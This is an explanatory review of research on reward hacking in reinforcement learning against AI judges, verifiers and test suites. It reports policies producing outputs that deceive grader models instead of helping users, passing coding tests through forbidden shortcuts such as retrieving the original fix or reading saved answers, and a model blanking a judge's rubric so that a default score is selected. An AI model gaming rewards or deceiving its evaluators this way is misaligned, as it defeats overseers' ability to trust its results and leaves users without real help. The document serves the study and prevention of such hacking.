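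A policy can also find such answers without being shown them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a policy that began giving meaningless answers on its own, while the trained math verifier that rewarded it became increasingly vulnerable to them.

A policy can also learn to get wrong answers accepted that look like ordinary work. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small policies on GSM8K's word problems, with rewards from general models that saw each solution but no reference answer. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's test answers before training and 91% after, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. One solution that the strongest judge accepted was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

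As a control, Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so it had failed to improve under the judges because of their rewards. The smaller policy made no clear gain with either type of reward.

Wang's results also show that a test on fixed data can be useful if the data come from the policy itself. Judges that better separated right from wrong in the policies' initial answers tended to accept fewer wrong ones later, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of judge and policy. But judges that did well on the initial test could still accept many wrong answers later. A Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.885 on the smaller policy's initial answers, but late in training it accepted 47% of that policy's wrong answers. For an OLMo judge of the same size, the figures were 0.829 and 89%.

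### Judges that copied gpt-oss-120b

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, followed distilled judges through much longer training, on general requests without verifiable answers. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores.

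Some of the small judges learned to return a score and nothing else. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO on the reward

*r* = 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²/81

where *s* is gpt-oss-120b's score and *ŝ* is the small judge's. A score that is one point off earns 0.99, and one that is three points off earns 0.89. This second stage mostly stopped the judges from producing unreadable outputs.

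The researchers then used each small judge as the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. They also had the judges' teacher, gpt-oss-120b, score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests at different points in training, to see whether its scores rose with the reward.

Most policies trained against judges that didn't reason reached the highest possible reward, but by the end of training, gpt-oss-120b's scores for them had fallen sharply. This happened with judges of every size, though with larger judges the scores peaked higher and fell later. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent the fall.

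When policies were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Scores still declined for policies trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

The table compares the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement.

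| Small judge | What it learned from gpt-oss-120b | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Fell in the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scores, with its rubrics | 89.7 | Fell in the end |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Fell in the end |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Fell in the end |
| 4B, reasoning | Reasoning and scores | 85.9 | Kept rising |
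| 8B, reasoning | Reasoning and scores | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Differences in agreement don't explain these outcomes. The policies hacked the judge with the highest agreement, which didn't reason but had a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each request. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet only the one that had learned from the teacher's reasoning led to policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. The other judge also reasoned, but it was trained by reinforcement learning alone.

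The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. A judge that used 43 tokens of reasoning on average led to more severe hacking than one that used 200, and neither did as well on average as the judge in the last row, which used 982. Two judges can score ordinary answers almost identically but score strange ones very differently. Learning the teacher's reasoning probably brings a small judge's scores closer to the teacher's on strange answers too.

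### Deceiving the teacher too

Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs and found that the policies had not become better at answering requests. The Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. Its outputs instead misled both the judge and gpt-oss-120b about their quality, and all 100 that the researchers inspected used this strategy. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b already contained safeguards against manipulation, which the researchers tried to strengthen but failed.

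The same policy's outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This put the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and behind only OpenAI's o3 among the models listed. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's other portion, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86% there, almost level with o3. The Qwen policies didn't do as well on this benchmark.

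The experiment therefore shows how faithfully a small judge can copy its teacher, gpt-oss-120b, but not whether the copy rewards good answers. Policies trained on less faithful copies exploited flaws that the teacher didn't share, so the exploitation showed up in the teacher's scores. When the copies were faithful, the policies exploited flaws that the teacher had too. Neither kind of exploitation helps users, and the second is harder to detect because it raises the teacher's scores.

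The study also doesn't compare distillation with environment feedback. The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone were rewarded for matching gpt-oss-120b's scores, so their labels came from the same teacher as the other judges' labels. Their failure is evidence about how a judge should learn from a teacher, but not about judges that learn from answer checks or test runs. The verifier in *SWE-RM* did learn from test results and was nearly as good a reward as the tests themselves, but the paper doesn't compare it with a distilled judge.

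A fair comparison would need tasks with known answers that can be hidden from the judges, such as math problems. Researchers could train one judge on a teacher's verdicts and another on the answer key, then train a separate policy against each judge for at least 1,000 steps without showing either judge the key. They could then grade both policies' answers against the key to see which policy had really improved.

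### Cheap verifiers in medicine, law and finance

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about weak judges. They worked with HealthBench, a collection of medical tasks, and PRBench, which covers law and finance. Each task comes with a rubric, and the verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In HealthBench, the reward is

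*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / (sum of the positive *w*ⱼ)

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *v*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Undesirable behavior has a negative weight. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to go to a hospital, 5 for asking about medication, and −5 for recommending a wrong dose. An answer that mentions the hospital but gets the dose wrong earns (10 − 5)/15, or about 0.33.

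The researchers tested 52 general models as verifiers and chose 12 to provide rewards for Qwen3 policies. None had special training for this work. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as reference judges. The researchers measured each verifier's agreement with these judges and also used them to score the finished policies.

The table shows some of the results on HealthBench's mix of ordinary and hard tasks. F1 is calculated in the usual way for the label "criterion met".

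| Verifier used in training | F1 against the reference judges | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | No completed run |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Grok 4.20 agreed with the reference judges much less than GPT-oss 20B did, but training against it produced a clearly better policy. Agreement was more informative at the bottom of the range, where LFM2 24B barely helped the larger policy and ruined the smallest, whose answers shrank to about one token. But Qwen3 8B also ruined its policies, despite having the same F1 as one of the best verifiers, and the researchers don't know why. They ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences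 in the table may be due to chance.

Agreement predicts so little partly because an error shared by a whole GRPO group does no harm. If a verifier wrongly gives all eight answers credit for the same criterion, F1 counts eight errors, but the advantages don't change. F1 also gives a 1-point criterion as much weight as a 10-point one.

Agreement was still useful when Qwen3 8B was left out as a verifier. The verifiers' accuracy then accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of verifier. With Qwen3 8B included, no measure of agreement accounted for more than a tenth of that variation for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

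#### What grading costs

Plesner and colleagues recommend Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google. Across the three domains, policies trained against it scored on average one point out of 100 below the best available choice and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than with the reference judges.

On HealthBench, grading 1,000 answers cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. A training run of 100 steps produces about 96,000 answers, which would cost about $43 to grade with Gemma and $12,800 with Claude. Most of the difference comes from Gemma's lower price per token, but the reference judges also made more calls because they graded each criterion separately.

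Choosing the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy cut costs by 99.7%, but the resulting policies scored 2.7 points below the best on average, and 6.2 points below on HealthBench's mixed tasks.

A frontier judge may still be worth paying for. Plesner and colleagues never trained a policy with one of their reference judges because it would have cost too much, so nobody knows how good that policy would have been. They also picked Gemma after seeing the training results, which a developer with a new task wouldn't have when making that choice.

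Even so, a cheap general model with a good rubric may already be adequate, so a developer planning to distill a judge should try one before paying for a teacher's verdicts.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the difference probably comes from the length of training. Plesner and colleagues scored their policies after about 50 steps in law and finance and 100 in medicine. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the strategy that deceived gpt-oss-120b began to spread rapidly only after 700 steps or more. Policies trained against their judges without reasoning also improved somewhat before declining. Gemma 4 26B hardly reasoned, writing only about 90 tokens to grade a whole answer, so its good results may belong to the same early phase.

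*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this explanation. It gave judges known biases and tracked how policies exploited them. Hacking began at widely varying times and did not appear in two settings. The researchers suspect that the policy in those settings rarely produced the overrated behavior and needed more time to find it. Lyu and colleagues' formula also predicts this delay, since a rare behavior has low exposure.

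The two studies also differ in what they could detect. Plesner and colleagues ran no dedicated test for reward hacking, and their final scores came from language models. They used three reference judges from different companies, which makes it less likely that all the judges share a weakness. The risk remains, since the outputs that deceived gpt-oss-120b also deceived GPT-4.1. In law and finance, the policies' answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. The longer answers may contain more useful detail, or the policies may have learned that longer answers score higher.

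Rubrics may also have helped, because it is harder to get credit for a specific fact that an answer doesn't contain than to get a high overall score. But rubrics alone aren't enough, since Liu and colleagues' policies hacked a judge that had them. That judge gave one overall score, whereas Plesner and colleagues' verifiers had to decide whether an answer met each criterion.

The evidence therefore supports training against a low-compute verifier for a short run if someone reads the outputs, but not keeping the same verifier for 1,000 steps.

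### Rewards that are calibrated probabilities

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tried to make the reward more trustworthy. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The judge reads a problem and an answer, without the reference answer, and returns only the probability that the answer is correct, with no written text.

To reduce position bias, they ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then correct the average, *p*, with

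*r* = σ(*a* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *b*)

where σ is the logistic function. They fitted *a* and *b* to 1,024 answers from four other models, each already marked right or wrong, which gave *a* = 1.04 and *b* = −0.56. A raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of about 0.71. The correction is a cheap way to combine the two kinds of label, since a small number of checked answers adjusts the confidence of a judge that learned elsewhere.

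They used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on problems from MATH, and compared the reward with four alternatives. The test was MATH500, a separate set of 500 MATH problems.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, same underlying model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge worked as well as the answer key as a source of reward, without access to it, and the random-reward run shows that training alone didn't cause the improvement. On the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the calibrated judge's expected calibration error was 0.074, about half the ordinary judge's 0.141. The average reward it gave stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign of hacking.

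However, the experiment doesn't show that calibration produced a better policy. The two judges' results differ by 1.3 points, which is within the noise of a single run. Both judges were good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.943 on the policy's own answers, and this may be what mattered. The best of Wang's judges had an AUC of 0.885 and still accepted many more wrong answers as training went on. The comparison with Wang's judges is rough, because the policies, problems and training settings differed.

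The judge was weaker on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave an average reward of 0.28 even though only 17% of the answers were right. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, a gap that could also be noise. The correction came from problems of mixed difficulty and didn't carry over to a set where most answers were wrong.

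On these problems, the judge was more useful as an addition to the answer key. A solution with the right answer earned 1, and one with a wrong answer earned up to 0.5, depending on how far it got before its first error. If the judge was certain that a ten-step solution first went wrong at step seven, the solution earned half of 6/10, or 0.3. This partial credit gave the policy something to learn from in the 42% to 51% of groups where all eight attempts failed. The policy trained this way reached 75.7%, again too close to the answer key's result to count as an improvement.

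These results come from one run per reward, on math alone, with a judge far larger than the policy. A run of 100 steps is also weak evidence of whether the judge would hold up over 1,000.

### Policies exploit tests too

Persuasive text has no effect on a test suite, but a policy can find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. Faulty tests can accept a bad patch by accident, and training also makes the policy look for such opportunities. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team (2026) measured how often this happened by training a Qwen coding model with test results as the reward, then evaluating it on three versions of SWE-bench. A monitor examined each trajectory for forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix.

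On average, 40.2% of attempts passed the tests without a shortcut and another 28.6% passed after using one, so more than two-fifths of the passes were suspect. During training, the overall pass rate could stay high while the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut fell.

The team then trained the model again and penalized any attempt that triggered the monitor. A reviewing model regularly checked for new shortcuts so that the monitor could cover them. Clean passes rose to 60.5% and suspect ones fell to 0.6%. The 0.6% may be too low, because the same monitor both shaped the training and measured the result. The model could have learned shortcuts that the monitor didn't detect.

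Removing known shortcuts from the environment helped only partly. In an earlier analysis of a model in such an environment, attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, but attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

For web pages, where tests can't measure appearance, the Qwen team compared language-model judges that only read the code or looked at screenshots with one that saw recordings of the page in use. Policies trained against the first kind of judge learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. With the judge that saw recordings, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

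The software around an evaluator can also be the weak point. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that passed every case by reading saved answers in their environment, when their true pass rate was 68%. In another case, a model was rewriting a code-quality judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. The model replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings that the software could read. The software then filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. This lowered the average error against the reference scores from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the empty instructions as the best version.
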